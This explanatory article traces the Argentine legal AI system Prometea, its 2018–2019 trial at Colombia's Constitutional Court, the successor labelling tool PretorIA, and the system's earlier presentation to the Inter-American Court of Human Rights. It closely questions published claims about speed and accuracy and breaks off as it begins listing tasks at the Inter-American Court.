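# Prometea abroad: Juan Gustavo Corvalán's court AI in Colombia and at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights

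## What was Prometea, and what problem did Colombia's Constitutional Court have?

Prometea is an artificial intelligence (AI) system for legal offices. The Buenos Aires city public prosecutor's office began building it in 2017 with the Innovation and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (IALAB) of the University of Buenos Aires law school. It searches files, assembles standard documents and, in some types of cases, proposes a draft legal opinion. Its developers began taking it outside Argentina in 2018. Colombia's Constitutional Court tested it briefly and later moved to a different IALAB system, PretorIA. The laboratory also presented Prometea as a tool for the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

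Juan Gustavo Corvalán, a judge in administrative and tax matters in Buenos Aires, directed the work while serving as the city's deputy attorney general for the same field. He headed the office that first used Prometea and co-directed IALAB, the laboratory that developed it. Many of the published figures about the system come from his own articles.

### An assistant for writing legal opinions

Prometea started in the prosecutor's office, which must give the judges a legal opinion proposing a solution when certain cases reach the city's Superior Court of Justice. Corvalán's section issued 912 such opinions in 2016, not counting criminal matters, according to Corvalán (2018), in *Inteligencia artificial*. The office keeps a template for each recurring subject, such as housing claims.

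In *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases*, a study from the Colombian research centre Dejusticia, Saavedra and Upegui (2021) separate Prometea's functions into assistance and prediction.

Prometea's first function was to help staff draft legal opinions. Corvalán described the process in September 2017, when the system was still experimental and staff checked every draft before it went for signature. A staff member opened a file and started Prometea by voice on a phone or by typing into a chat window. The program prompted for the file number, copied the case heading from the Superior Court's website and offered a template for the subject the user named. After more questions and answers, it added the laws and decrees the opinion needed. It displayed a warning if a deadline had passed or a formal requirement was missing. The user could then print the draft, download it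 or email it to a colleague for correction.

Later versions could also search for precedents, calculate time limits and produce reports. Prometea generated some documents without human input, while others needed a person to fill in missing information. The developers used supervised learning to sort and find documents. In this method, people label examples, and the program learns from them how to label new texts.

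Prediction is the more ambitious part, and the office was still preparing it in 2017. According to *Prometea* (Corvalán, 2020), the developers had since trained the program on more than 2,400 judgments and 1,400 of the office's earlier opinions, grouped by topic and subtopic. When a user enters a case number, the program finds the lower courts' rulings in that case among more than 300,000 documents on court websites and compares them with its own database. If it finds a match, it proposes the solution the office proposed before and writes the corresponding draft. A prosecutor who agrees with the draft only has to sign it and send it to the court.

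So the module finds an old case that looks similar and applies its answer to the new one, on the assumption that the facts are alike in the ways that matter. It doesn't reason about what the law requires in the new case. This approach is sensible for a steady stream of near-identical housing claims. It is less reliable when a file is worded like earlier ones but differs in a fact that ought to change the result, and the prosecutor who reads the draft has to catch the difference. Corvalán stresses that every step of the process is traceable, so that nobody faces a "black box". Traceability would help a prosecutor see which precedents the program used, but the prosecutor would still have to judge whether they were the right ones.

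The deputy attorney general's office for criminal law also adopted Prometea, but without the predictive module.

### Time saved and accuracy

In 2020 the Inter-American Development Bank published a study of Prometea by Elsa Estévez, Sebastián Linares Lejarraga and Pablo Fillottrani. An article from Universidad del Rosario (2026), the Bogotá university that took part in testing Prometea in Colombia, repeats the study's main time figures. The time needed for a procurement document (the specifications on which suppliers bid) fell from 90 minutes to one minute. The time needed for a request for trial, in which a prosecutor asks to take a criminal case to court, fell from 167 days to 38.

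Both figures compare work done by hand with the same work done using Prometea, but they measure different things. The first is the time taken to draft a single document. The second is in days, and the university's article doesn't make clear whether it covers one case or a batch. Corvalán's own figures in days are for batches: 1,000 opinions on housing rights took 45 days, down from 174. If the bank's figure is also for a batch, no single defendant's wait fell from 167 days to 38.

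The baselines also vary by source. Corvalán puts the procurement document at two hours by hand, half an hour more than the bank's study does. Neither of the bank's two examples is much evidence about prediction, because preparing a procurement document means filling in a form correctly, and the criminal prosecutors worked without the predictive module. The two figures support a claim about document automation, which is useful but much less remarkable than prediction.

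The Rosario article goes too far in calling the Argentine results indisputable. Saving time doesn't show that the drafts are accurate, and checking them may take up the time saved on typing.

The evidence on accuracy is thinner. Corvalán reports a 96% "success rate" for predictions made in under 20 seconds, but he doesn't define success where he gives the number. It could mean that prosecutors signed 96% of the drafts unchanged, that the program picked the right template, or something else. *Inteligencia artificial en el sistema judicial argentino*, a working paper by Böhmer, Guillen and Zamarreño (2026) that draws on earlier reports, gives 90% instead.

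Corvalán does give case-by-case results for one test. In August 2019 Prometea began operating in a civil jurisdiction of Buenos Aires Province, outside the city, on lawsuits over traffic accidents. It had to determine whether anything, such as the victim's own conduct, had broken the causal link between the accident and the damage. The testers ran 18 randomly chosen judgments through the program in four minutes and marked 17 results as correct. Two of the 17 were not traffic cases, and the program rightly passed them to a person. In the other 15 it answered that the link was unbroken. A program that always gave this answer would have done at least as well on the 16 traffic cases. In Corvalán's own survey of files from the province, however, the link had broken in 29.1% of cases. The test sample was too small and too uniform to show whether Prometea could identify such cases.

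Other descriptions of the system overlap, so they add less information than their number suggests. The page on Prometea from fAIr LAC, the Development Bank's AI initiative, lists the same three characteristics and four groups of functions as Corvalán's article, in nearly the same words.

Böhmer and colleagues count 658 cases that used Prometea between 2017 and 2020, on housing, labour disputes and the rights of people with disabilities. They also report a rise from about 130 to 490 cases a month. The two figures can't describe the same thing, since 658 cases would take less than six weeks at the higher rate. Prometea needed intensive retraining to handle new kinds of case. In 2024, when the Colombian project was several years old, Prometea's developers began to replace it with ChatGPT and similar tools for some tasks.

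### The tutela and the path of a docket

The Constitutional Court's problem starts with the tutela, a fast court claim that the 1991 Constitution created and Colombians use a great deal. Anyone can bring one before any judge to protect a fundamental right. Judges must decide it within ten days and give it priority over everything except habeas corpus. People can use it only when they have no other judicial remedy, or provisionally, to prevent irreparable harm.

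Whatever the outcome, the file doesn't stay where it is. Judges must send every tutela decision to the Constitutional Court for possible review. Each file, or docket, contains the lower courts' decisions. Saavedra and Upegui trace its path through the Court:

1. **Referral and numbering.** The docket arrives and the Court's secretariat gives it an internal number. The Secretary General then decides which range of numbers comes up for analysis.
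2. **Preselection.** Law student interns prepare a summary of a docket, with the parties, the facts, the earlier rulings and the legal issues. A unit of nine officials, one from each justice's office, supervises them and proposes cases. A justice of the Selection Chamber may also propose a case, and any citizen may ask the Chamber to consider one.
3. **Selection.** The Selection Chamber, two justices whom the Court draws by lot each month, chooses the decisions to review.
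4. **Insistence.** If the Chamber leaves a case out, certain authorities have 15 calendar days to ask it to look again. These are any justice of the Court, the Attorney General, the Ombudsman and the national agency that defends the state in court.
5. **Review or archive.** A selected case goes to a panel of three justices or, if it is important enough, to the full Court. Any other docket goes back to the court that first heard it, which archives it.

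The two justices ordinarily see only dockets that someone has preselected or a citizen has raised, so most claims go no further than the sorting by interns and staff.

The decree that governs the tutela lets the two justices choose cases "with no express grounds and at their sole discretion". Nobody has a right to have their case selected or to appeal a refusal, and in 1996 the Court held that leaving a case out does not violate the parties' rights. Review exists so that the Court can settle what fundamental rights mean for the whole country, not to give every case a third hearing.

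Discretion on this scale is open to abuse. In the Pretelt scandal, Justice Jorge Pretelt Chaljub was accused of taking bribes to influence the selection of certain tutelas. In 2015, new rules replaced the Court's single article on selection with five and set out written criteria. Some concern the law, such as a novel question or a lower court's disregard of precedent. Others concern the claimant, above all the urgency of protecting a right, and a further group includes the fight against corruption. The list is not exhaustive. The Chamber must now name the criteria behind its selections, but it need not give reasons for each one, and its deliberations remain confidential. The Court reports on the process and assigns the selected cases at random in a public hearing, which it puts on YouTube.

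### More dockets than anyone could read

In 2019 the Court received 620,242 tutela dockets, about 12,000 a week. That is more than 1,300 a week for each of the preselection unit's nine officials, which partly explains why interns do so much of the reading. That year the Court issued 404 tutela decisions, 364 from panels of three and 40 from the full Court, or roughly one decision for every 1,500 dockets. As Saavedra and Upegui point out, this ratio is only a rough guide to how many cases the Court selects, because one decision may resolve several dockets.

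The Court thus mainly needed help with reading. Somebody had to search thousands of files a week for the few hundred a year that raised a new question or showed a person in urgent need. Prometea's clearest savings in Buenos Aires had come from writing, in an office that already knew which cases it had to answer. Its methods for classifying documents might carry over to Bogotá, but the module that repeated earlier solutions was a much poorer fit, because the justices look partly for cases unlike the earlier ones. Mistakes would also be harder to notice. A prosecutor sees a bad draft and can correct it, but a docket that a program wrongly ranks low goes back to the archive unless a citizen or one of the authorities intervenes.

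The Court's load has grown since then. In February 2026 its president, Paola Meneses, told the newspaper *El Tiempo* that 5,000 tutelas were arriving each day, according to the Universidad del Rosario. The university puts the 2019 figure at about 2,400, which fits the annual total only if it counts working days. If Meneses was counting the same way, the daily number has roughly doubled. By August she put it at 5,600, many of them about health care, according to Semana's *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte* (2026). She expected the Court to need until 2028 to catch up, even with other courts taking what cases they could.

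## How did Prometea reach the Colombian court, and what was the public told?

Prometea reached the Constitutional Court through a meeting on the uses of technology in public law, which the Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá held in September 2018. The participants included Corvalán; Martha Sáchica, the Court's Secretary General, who also taught at the university; and Grenfieth Sierra Cadena, a law professor there. Sierra Cadena set up further meetings with academics and judicial officials, where they discussed the Court's workload and the tall stacks of dockets in the corridors of Sáchica's department. According to Saavedra and Upegui, Corvalán thought Prometea might help and asked to see the problem firsthand. The university offered to pay, so Corvalán and an IALAB engineer visited the Court and interviewed staff. Through the Court's president, Alejandro Linares, they came up with the idea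 of a proof of concept, a short trial to see whether Prometea could serve the purpose.

A section title in *Implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial en las Altas Cortes de Colombia* (Sierra Cadena, 2024) begins "Between chance and friendship". The phrase fits because the Court looked at other tools only after trying Prometea.

### The trial

The parties signed a memorandum of understanding on 14 November 2018. Saavedra and Upegui give IALAB as the Argentine signatory, but the memorandum's title, which appears in their bibliography, names the Buenos Aires prosecutor's office. Sierra Cadena cites the same title and lists Corvalán and Linares among the people behind the document. The formal party was therefore almost certainly the prosecutor's office, which would make a foreign public prosecutor the Court's Argentine partner for the trial. The two institutions are easy to confuse because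 Corvalán held posts at both. The University of Buenos Aires replaced the prosecutor's office in the memoranda of 2019 and 2020.

The parties agreed to standardise information about the Court's procedures so that the Court could soon try Prometea on some of them. They wanted to use it to automate routine paperwork in Sáchica's department and to experiment on rulings from the lower courts and the Court itself, in a field of the Court's choosing. The Court chose the right to health.

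Universidad de los Andes' *Herramientas digitales al servicio de la justicia en Colombia* (2021), the record of a March 2019 panel discussion, describes the procedure. The database held scanned tutela rulings, grouped by wording and meaning. A judge chose a category, in this case health, and the program applied its algorithm's preset criteria to produce a list of priority cases. It also counted the claims by region and population group, and the number that lower courts had refused.

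The trial ended in January 2019, after about ten weeks, and the partners presented it at the Universidad del Rosario on 5 February. Sierra Cadena dates the presentation to 25 January, which the Universidad de los Andes record gives as the day work on the trial ended. The same record gives the start date as 15 January 2018, which must be an error because the Court first heard of Prometea eight months later.

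### The 32 priority cases

IALAB's main claim about the trial was that the tool had processed 2,016 decisions and suggested 32 priority cases in under two minutes, a job that would have taken a person 96 working days.

That works out at exactly 21 decisions per working day. Such an even result suggests that the 96 days were estimated from an assumed reading speed, not timed. That speed may be fair for a careful reading. But at 21 a day, the Court would have needed about 114 people doing nothing else to keep up with the dockets it received in 2019, so the 96 days may not reflect how its staff really worked.

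The program was almost certainly faster than a person, but its usefulness depends on whether it found the right cases. It flagged 32 of 2,016 decisions, or 1.6%. Neither IALAB's figures nor Corvalán's own account shows who judged those 32 cases urgent, what standard they used, or how many of the other 1,984 decisions were urgent. Without that information, the published results can't show whether the program chose cases better than random selection would have.

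A single batch of 2,016 decisions could have shown little about missed cases. Sierra Cadena reports that the Court selected 407 of 633,463 tutelas for review in 2022, about one in 1,550. At that rate, the justices would select one or two from the batch. The comparison is rough because the Court doesn't necessarily select every urgent case, but a proper test would have needed tens of thousands of decisions that staff had already sorted.

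In his 2020 article, Corvalán writes that Prometea, using machine learning under human supervision, cut the Constitutional Court's search for urgent cases "from 96 days to just 2 minutes". He lists this among Prometea's applications and proofs of concept without saying which this was. The Court had tried the tool once, on a sample of 2,016 cases, less than a day's intake. Corvalán leaves out the sample and instead mentions the 2,700 tutelas that arrived each day, so a reader could easily conclude that the Court now used Prometea to select its cases.

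Corvalán also reports that Prometea sped up paperwork, producing 14 documents in 16 minutes where a person needed two hours and 40 minutes. He calls this a 937% gain in efficiency, but his figures show a tenfold increase, which is a gain of 900%. This is the more believable of the two results, because the task is much like what Prometea already did in Buenos Aires and a clerk can quickly see whether a form is right.

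The Court drew up its own list of results in its management report for 2018–2019, which Saavedra and Upegui quote. It recorded five points:

- problems in capturing information, and in the quality of what was captured;
- problems in getting a program to read natural language, and lessons on how to group information to make this easier;
- open questions about the code and the intellectual property rights over it;
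- variables that could introduce bias as the machine learned;
- the need to coordinate the various technology projects in the Court and the wider judiciary.

None of them includes a figure for speed or accuracy. The first, second and fourth also bear directly on IALAB's claim, because a program that works from poor scans or learns from skewed variables can produce a shortlist quickly and still get it wrong. The third was a practical worry, since the court might come to depend on software it didn't own.

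### Publicity and questions

The Universidad del Rosario advertised the February presentation as a chance to see the "first artificial intelligence system for justice" at the Constitutional Court, and the Court promoted the event on Twitter. In Argentina, the legal site DPI Cuántico had published the trial's figures a day earlier and reported that IALAB, the prosecutor's office and the Universidad del Rosario had created an "unprecedented tool".

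In March, two months after the trial ended, Sierra Cadena told the legal newspaper *Ámbito Jurídico* that the Court was the first supreme court to apply Prometea in an "active, executive manner". *La inteligencia artificial como instrumento salvador en la descongestión de los despachos* (De León Vargas, 2020) reproduces another passage, apparently from the same interview, in which he was more careful. He said that Prometea was at a pilot stage, was not a complete project and concerned only health tutelas, and that judges would supply the criteria. But he also said that the system would "decide" on the basis of statistical analysis and learn as it went along. Linares said that the tool would let citizens monitor the Court and check the status of their requests. The reported results of the trial include neither benefit.

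People at other universities and in civil society reacted to what looked like a finished system that nobody had discussed with them. On 12 March 2019 the Universidad de los Andes held its panel, with Sierra Cadena and Sáchica among the speakers. The promoters stressed that Prometea was a pilot, that it gave administrative support and that the judge would make every decision. They said staff could go back to the cases it discarded, which was only partly reassuring because staff had little time to do so. The promoters also said the system would at first handle only simple cases because its database had nothing to compare complex ones with, a serious limit at a court that looks partly for new legal questions.

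According to the Universidad de los Andes record, the panel's concerns fell under three headings.

The public didn't know which criteria the pilot had used, or whether the Court could change them as the country changed. The promoters said citizens would be able to consult the software and its code if the project went ahead, but it was unclear where.

Panellists raised the risk of discrimination. They cited COMPAS, a program used in the United States to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which they said had rated Black people as higher risks. Prometea's promoters answered that people would check whether each of its suggestions was sound.

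Some speakers worried about formalism. They doubted that a program could capture ideas such as fairness, whose meaning people keep disputing, and feared that the tutela would lose some of its human character.

The record also warns against applying an algorithm designed for one jurisdiction in another. It recommends audits and evaluation in stages, including a check on whether Prometea selected the same cases the Court would have chosen without it. The claim about the 32 cases lacked this check, which the panel had requested within five weeks of the presentation.

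In June Datasketch, one of the civil society groups following the project, wrote that people had been led to see Prometea as a cure for the Court's congestion without knowing its full scope or how it might affect their fundamental rights. Several academics and a group that included Datasketch, Dejusticia and the digital rights organisation Fundación Karisma then approached the Court. On 8 July 2019 they held a workshop there with Sáchica's help. Assistant justices, members of the Court's systems team and the coordinator of tutela selection took part, so the critics spoke with the people who would have to use the tool.

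Saavedra and Upegui concluded in 2021 that the publicity was well ahead of the work. They thought the partners had shown an existing Argentine product, with its own screens and functions, and the audience had mistaken it for the Court's system. They criticised communications "veering toward bombast", but found the Court's own announcements reasonable on the whole. These covered the trial in early 2019, development in early 2020 and the system itself that July. Dejusticia had itself taken part in the 2019 debate, but the dates support its main finding. When Sierra Cadena spoke of active use in March 2019, the Court hadn't yet decided whether to build anything.

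### Choosing a developer and finding the money

After the trial, the Full Chamber, made up of all the Court's justices, wanted to look at other options before committing. Money was a second obstacle, because the Court has no funds of its own and depends on the Superior Council of the Judiciary, which manages the judicial branch's budget.

Both problems led back to the Universidad del Rosario. Since late 2017 the university had been building the Transformational Leadership Alliance for the Justice Sector, a programme to strengthen the courts with private money. Contributors included the Bogotá Chamber of Commerce, the banks Bancolombia and Davivienda, the oil company Ecopetrol and the energy group Enel. The Alliance had started looking for useful technology before the trial ended. In December 2018, according to the Spanish edition of Dejusticia's study from the digital rights group Derechos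 Digitales, the Chamber signed an agreement with the Fastrack Institute, an innovation consultancy. The Chamber contributed US$40,000 for the institute to identify technologies that could make the justice system more transparent.

An open call brought in 14 proposals from nine countries. The Alliance then narrowed its aim to the review of tutelas and invited five groups to make specific proposals: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), New York University, IALAB, Eyss and Aidragon. The university later said IALAB won because of its concrete technical approach, expertise, cost, timetable, and knowledge of the Court from the earlier pilot.

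That last reason gave IALAB an obvious head start. The university leading the Alliance had also been a partner in the trial and had co-published Corvalán's 2019 book on Prometea. This doesn't show that a better proposal lost, but the explanation of the choice comes from the university itself and includes no prices or scores for the other four bids, so outsiders can't judge how close the contest was.

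In late 2019 the university and the Chamber signed an agreement worth 388 million Colombian pesos, roughly US$115,000 at the time. It covered both the new system and a workshop run by the Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values at MIT for members of Colombia's high courts, so the cost of the software alone is unclear. The Alliance separately gave the judicial branch a server worth US$22,481. Neither the Court nor the Superior Council would pay to develop or use the system under the second memorandum, which the Court signed with the two universities in 2019.

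The arrangement kept the funders out of the design. The Alliance supported the Universidad del Rosario, which managed the project. The Court defined the problem and its requirements, and IALAB did the technical work. Saavedra and Upegui describe this as a kind of firewall. The separation matters because banks and other large companies can be defendants in tutelas and should have no say in which cases reach the justices. On paper, the Chamber had no role in developing the system, although its agreement allowed it to assign staff to support the university and to follow the system's progress.

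### From Prometea to PretorIA

Development began in October 2019, with a team from the different justices' offices. On 1 November the developers explained the basic concepts of AI and the features of Prometea. On 25 November the two sides went through the factual situations the system would have to recognise, and on 13 December they defined its search criteria. On 16 December the developers explained the project's method. They again started with health.

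The Court's public statements were now more accurate. On 21 November its president, Gloria Ortiz, told business leaders at the Chamber of Commerce about a pilot that would start in January. The Court repeatedly said that the tool would complement its staff, not replace them. Early in 2020 *El Tiempo* ran an interview with Ortiz under the headline that the Court now used AI to handle its flood of tutelas. When asked whether the system was working yet, Ortiz, who still called it Prometea, answered, "We are training the system."

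During this phase the Court and the developers chose the name PretorIA, after the praetor, a magistrate of ancient Rome. The team presented its results to the Full Chamber on 30 June 2020, and the justices approved implementation the next day. The Court introduced PretorIA to the public by video on 27 July, but the system was not yet ready for use. A third memorandum covered installation, and the Court's technical staff spent the rest of the year studying and testing what IALAB had built. No deployment was planned before 2021.

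The new name didn't end the confusion. IALAB's web page on the Court credited PretorIA with finding the 32 priority cases in under two minutes, although the trial had used Prometea and PretorIA doesn't suggest cases. Saavedra and Upegui suspect that someone had replaced one name with the other on an old page, because the page's video came from the 2019 presentation. De León Vargas's article, published in December 2020, still described Colombia as about to launch a system called Prometea that would resolve tutelas. Universidad del Rosario, which brought Corvalán to the Court, still describes PretorIA as Prometea under a new name in *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026).

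## What does PretorIA do, and is it in use?

PretorIA labels the lower courts' rulings in tutela dockets so that staff can find relevant cases without reading every page. It doesn't draft documents or recommend cases. Saavedra and Upegui, who interviewed the Court's Secretary General and technical team, describe the system as it stood in December 2020, before it went into use.

### Functions and modules

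PretorIA mainly labels rulings according to circumstances that the Court has defined in advance, such as a claimant who is a minor or lives in extreme poverty. Its other three functions let staff search by label or word, view a list of the labels found in a ruling, and produce statistics on a set of rulings. The Court calls the lists "summaries", but they contain no account of the facts, so an intern still has to write one.

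PretorIA has six modules. The integrator fetches the documents. Some courts send them through an existing case management system, others through an electronic channel that the Court opened in July 2020, and a few still send paper, which needs scanning. The extractor extracts the text from each document. The loader registers the text and passes it, with the necessary settings, to the classifier, which applies the labels. A database stores the results, and a gateway connects all the modules. Each module runs independently, so the Court can add new ones without rebuilding the rest.

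An early mistake in this chain affects the later steps. If a poor scan garbles a key word, for example, the classifier can't match it. The Court had already learned from the 2018–2019 trial that capturing information was a problem.

### Rules written by people

The classifier was rule-based when Saavedra and Upegui described it. The Court's team decided which words, sentence structures and combinations of the two should trigger each label.

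Here is an invented example. Suppose the Court wants a label for cases in which a health insurer has refused to treat a child. Its staff might define three patterns:

- **A:** words showing that the patient is a child, such as "minor" or "her seven-year-old son";
- **B:** words showing a refusal, such as "denied authorisation" or "did not approve";
- **C:** words showing that the insurer has since provided the treatment.

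PretorIA applies a label if a ruling contains the wording that the label's rule requires and none that it excludes. A ruling that mentions an insurer which "denied authorisation for the minor's surgery" gets the label, but one about an insurer that "left the girl's request unanswered" does not, although a human reader would probably include it. Staff can add the missing wording to the rule, but only after someone notices the mistake.

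A supervised learning program, like the one that sorted documents for Prometea, would instead learn from labelled rulings. It might recognise the unanswered request even if nobody had anticipated the phrase, but staff could find it harder to tell why it gave a ruling a particular label. Explicit rules are easier to inspect and correct, but experts need a lot of time to write and test them.

IALAB's infographic on PretorIA advertised "supervised machine learning" and prediction. Sierra Cadena also describes the system as supervised machine learning, and quotes Corvalán attributing its "white box" predictions to topic modelling, a statistical technique for finding themes in groups of documents.

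The evidence for explicit rules is stronger. It comes from the people who were taking over the software, and the Court's calendar of handover sessions supports their account. In September 2020 IALAB taught the Court's team to write classification rules and regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The team would have had little use for those lessons if the program worked out its own rules. IALAB may have used statistical methods to find promising keywords before people turned them into rules, which would explain part of the disagreement.

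The first set of labels covered the right to health. Sierra Cadena counts 33 criteria and says they fall into five categories, though he lists six: the judge's decision, the type of service, the claimant's insurance affiliation, the claimant's health, membership of a specially protected group, and the remedy sought. IALAB, lawyers from the Universidad del Rosario and delegates from the justices' offices worked for more than 40 days to define them. According to Corvalán, the Court's delegates and the team preparing the data at first understood some criteria differently, and the Court had to refine its definitions.

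### Checking the labels

The Court planned to test PretorIA by having staff label a batch of rulings by hand and compare their labels with the program's. Staff would then rewrite the rules that performed badly or drop the label. The technical team told Saavedra and Upegui that after labelling the first 2,500 rulings, staff would have to repeat the exercise periodically for as long as the Court used this method, partly because the Court's interests would change.

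This plan was sensible but labour-intensive. According to Corvalán, reading a ruling, finding its keywords and checking the result twice took an average of 36 minutes, so 2,500 rulings would take 1,500 hours. The three steps he lists add up to 41 minutes, so the true figure may be higher.

Saavedra and Upegui mention tests of the hit rate but give no results. Sierra Cadena reports 92% reliability in the pilot and 80% in the implementation phase, when the criteria were more complex. His footnote cites an article that Corvalán published in early 2018, months before the Court first heard of Prometea, so it can't be the source of a result from Colombia. Sierra Cadena may have learned the figures from the project itself, but he doesn't explain what "reliability" means or how many rulings the testers used.

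The definition makes a big difference. If 80% means that the program was right about four in five individual labels, it would make an average of six or seven mistakes per ruling across the 33 labels. A high overall score can also hide a useless label. If a circumstance appears in only 2% of rulings, a program that never applies the label will be right 98% of the time but miss every case the Court wanted to find.

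A more useful test would measure, for each label, what share of the rulings given it were wrongly labeled and what share of the rulings that should have it were missed. Missed rulings matter more here, because staff can discard an irrelevant ruling once they open it but may never see one that the search left out.

Saavedra and Upegui expected few problems with speed, since a computer can label texts faster than a person can. Faster labelling may not save the Court time, though, because staff who don't trust the labels will read the rulings anyway. The two researchers suggest better measures, such as whether interns prepare their summaries faster with PretorIA, or whether the Selection Chamber gets through more dockets in its month.

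### A new system or an adaptation?

Saavedra and Upegui argue that PretorIA is a separate system from Prometea. Their main points of comparison are these:

| | Prometea in Buenos Aires | PretorIA at the Constitutional Court |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Helps prosecutors write an opinion proposing how to resolve a case | Helps staff find rulings that the Court may want to review |
| Interface | Conversation by voice or text, on various devices | Web page for desktop computers |
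| Data | Databases on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers, outside the prosecutor's office | Databases at the Court |
| Prediction | Proposes a solution based on earlier cases | None |

Other accounts stress PretorIA's continuity with Prometea. Sierra Cadena describes a single project, called Prometea in its pilot phase and renamed PretorIA during implementation. Even the Court's 2019 memorandum with the two universities refers in its title to a system based on the "Prometea" experience.

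Both descriptions are partly right. Saavedra and Upegui overstate slightly when they write that the two systems have little in common, since the same laboratory built both and Prometea already classified and searched documents. But they are right that PretorIA lacks Prometea's best-known function, proposing an outcome, and that is the difference that matters most to a court. It also means that Prometea's success rates and time savings can't serve as evidence for PretorIA.

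The Court also had more control over PretorIA than a buyer of a finished product would. It hired two computer scientists with AI experience and two statisticians, who studied the source code and planned to make their own changes. This reduced the risk that the Court would depend indefinitely on IALAB.

### Could a missed label affect people's rights?

Saavedra and Upegui found no tangible risk to individual rights. PretorIA labels the texts of rulings and, unlike the risk-scoring programs that worry critics of AI in criminal justice, does not make predictions about people. It organises information that the Court already has, and it should work just as well with the parties' names removed. Details such as age or ethnicity matter only because they may show that a claimant belongs to a specially protected group. People still decide which cases to preselect and select. Nobody has a right to have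 their case selected, and the parties have already had the chance to appeal by the time it reaches the Court.

This is a good argument about the parties' own legal entitlements, but the Court also reviews tutelas for the benefit of people who are not parties. Some of its decisions have *inter comunis* effects, meaning they extend to others in the same situation who never brought a claim. A missed label could therefore do harm without violating anyone's right to selection. Suppose an insurer finds a new way to refuse a treatment, and the only ruling that clearly describes it doesn't match the Court's patterns. Staff who search by label won't find the ruling, and other patients may lose a possible precedent.

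Saavedra and Upegui recognise this wider interest and recommend monitoring both the hit rate and the daily work of preselection, but they don't object to the system because of it. Two points support their view. Interns working through thousands of dockets a week also miss things, and if hundreds of dockets raise the same problem, the Court doesn't need to find them all.

But a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time. If it lacks a phrase that a judge habitually uses, it can exclude every ruling by that judge, whereas a tired intern may overlook a single docket. The risk is greatest when a problem is rare or so new that the Court has no label for it, which matters because novelty is one of the Court's criteria for selection.

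Labels can miss what makes a case important to other courts. *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), one of the Constitutional Court's best-known rulings on AI, began as a tutela that a mother filed on behalf of her autistic son against a health insurer, over the fees it charged for his care. The appeal judge had used ChatGPT to support the decision, and when the Court reviewed the case, it went beyond the fees and set out guidelines on AI for the whole judiciary. Labels for the boy's age, diagnosis and claim could have described the dispute accurately and still left out the judge's use of ChatGPT.

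How much this matters depends on how staff use PretorIA. A missed label does little harm if they examine dockets as before and treat the labels as extra information. But if they open only the dockets that a search returns, the labels effectively become a first round of selection. In 2020 the Court had no plans to remove the interns or reduce their number, which suggests that it intended the safer approach.

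### What happened after 2020

The Court probably uses PretorIA, but the later accounts are secondhand and disagree on basic facts. The most specific is *Colombia* (2026), a web page on AI in criminal justice from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, with information as of March 2026. It describes PretorIA as a "trained search engine" that staff use alongside the traditional review of each case. It gives 2020 as the year of implementation. The justices approved the system that year, but the technical team was still deciding in December which labels to put into use, so work with real dockets can't have begun much before 2021.

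The Blavatnik School reports that PretorIA processes about 4,500 cases a day, but doesn't say who counted them or over what period. On the same page, it puts the Court's intake at more than 600,000 tutelas a year, which PretorIA would process in about 133 days at that rate. But the daily figure is close to the number of tutelas that were arriving each day by early 2026, so most likely somebody took that number and assumed that PretorIA processed them all.

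Another reason for caution is that the school lists Prometea as a second tool in use at the Court but gives two figures that don't show the Court uses it today. They are the same figures Corvalán gives, the 96% success rate from Buenos Aires and the cut from 96 days to two minutes in the Court's trial.

The 4,500 figure would also mean that PretorIA had expanded well beyond health. According to Sierra Cadena, health accounted for 24.7% of the rights claimed in the tutelas the Court received in 2022. The right to petition, which entitles people to an answer from the authorities, accounted for 46.5%, and due process for 16.7%. With only its original health labels, PretorIA would find little in most dockets. The Court's technical team could have written rules for other rights. The Blavatnik School describes the system as if it covered tutelas in general, but doesn't say which labels the Court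 added or when.

The school quotes an unnamed Colombian lawyer who in July 2025 called PretorIA valuable for detecting cases and improving efficiency. This is some evidence that lawyers think well of PretorIA, but it isn't a measurement of its results. The Court's backlog doesn't establish whether PretorIA helps either, since the backlog might have been even worse without it.

The Court had also promised to publish the source code, tutorials and manuals. In 2020 it described PretorIA as open source but said that the supplier had not yet delivered the code and that the tutorials would follow once the system was finished. It is unclear whether the Court has kept these promises. Saavedra and Upegui thought the law on access to public information would cover the way PretorIA works, although the Court might try to invoke the confidentiality of the Selection Chamber's deliberations. A refusal would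 be awkward because, as the Blavatnik School reports, the Court has itself held that authorities violated a citizen's right to public information by withholding the source code of a public health app.

Publishing the rules would be especially useful, because outsiders could run them on rulings and look for the cases they miss. Lawyers might try to manipulate the labels by including the right phrases in their claims, but they would have only indirect influence because PretorIA labels judges' rulings, not the claims themselves.

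Confusion over PretorIA's role continues. In July 2026 Erick Rincón, dean of the law faculty at the Universidad del Rosario, said in the university's magazine that PretorIA makes the selection according to the judge's criteria, but that it doesn't replace a judge's decision and only supports an administrative procedure. He may have meant the preliminary sorting, but the two justices of the Selection Chamber make the selection itself. Selection also isn't administrative, since the Court held in a 1995 decision, cited by Saavedra and Upegui, that it is a judicial act. The magazine article also warns of decisions made in a "dark box", although Sierra Cadena, a professor at the same university, presents PretorIA as a white box that people can audit and explain.

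### The judiciary's rules on AI

Ruling T-323 mainly concerned generative AI, programs such as ChatGPT that produce new text. As documented in 2020, PretorIA produces only labels, lists and statistics, so the ruling's reasoning about how judges use ChatGPT applies to it at most by analogy.

The later guidelines, which the Superior Council of the Judiciary adopted on 16 December 2024, are more relevant. The Blavatnik School interprets them as covering AI systems in general and as binding within the judicial branch, which would mean they apply to PretorIA. They require that AI not replace human reasoning and that its results be explainable. Users must verify the results, disclose that they used AI and keep a detailed record.

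PretorIA's written rules should make its labels fairly easy to explain, and regular hand labelling would be a good way to check them. Staff could also record which searches led them to each docket they propose. These records could give the Court information it has lacked about how much the labels influence its choice of cases.

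## What did the Inter-American Court and other bodies do with Prometea?

Prometea's developers were presenting it as a tool for the Inter-American Court of Human Rights months before they took it to Colombia. The court, based in San José, Costa Rica, decides whether states have violated the American Convention on Human Rights. It also gives advisory opinions, which interpret human rights law without deciding a dispute, such as one on climate change from July 2025 (CARI, *Boletín del Instituto de Derecho Internacional*, 2025).

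### Three office tasks

The earliest figures come from slides of May 2018. Macchiavelli Agrelo (2018), in *Inteligencia Artificial al servicio de los derechos*, listed three processes at the Court to which Prometea "is applied" as a virtual assistant:

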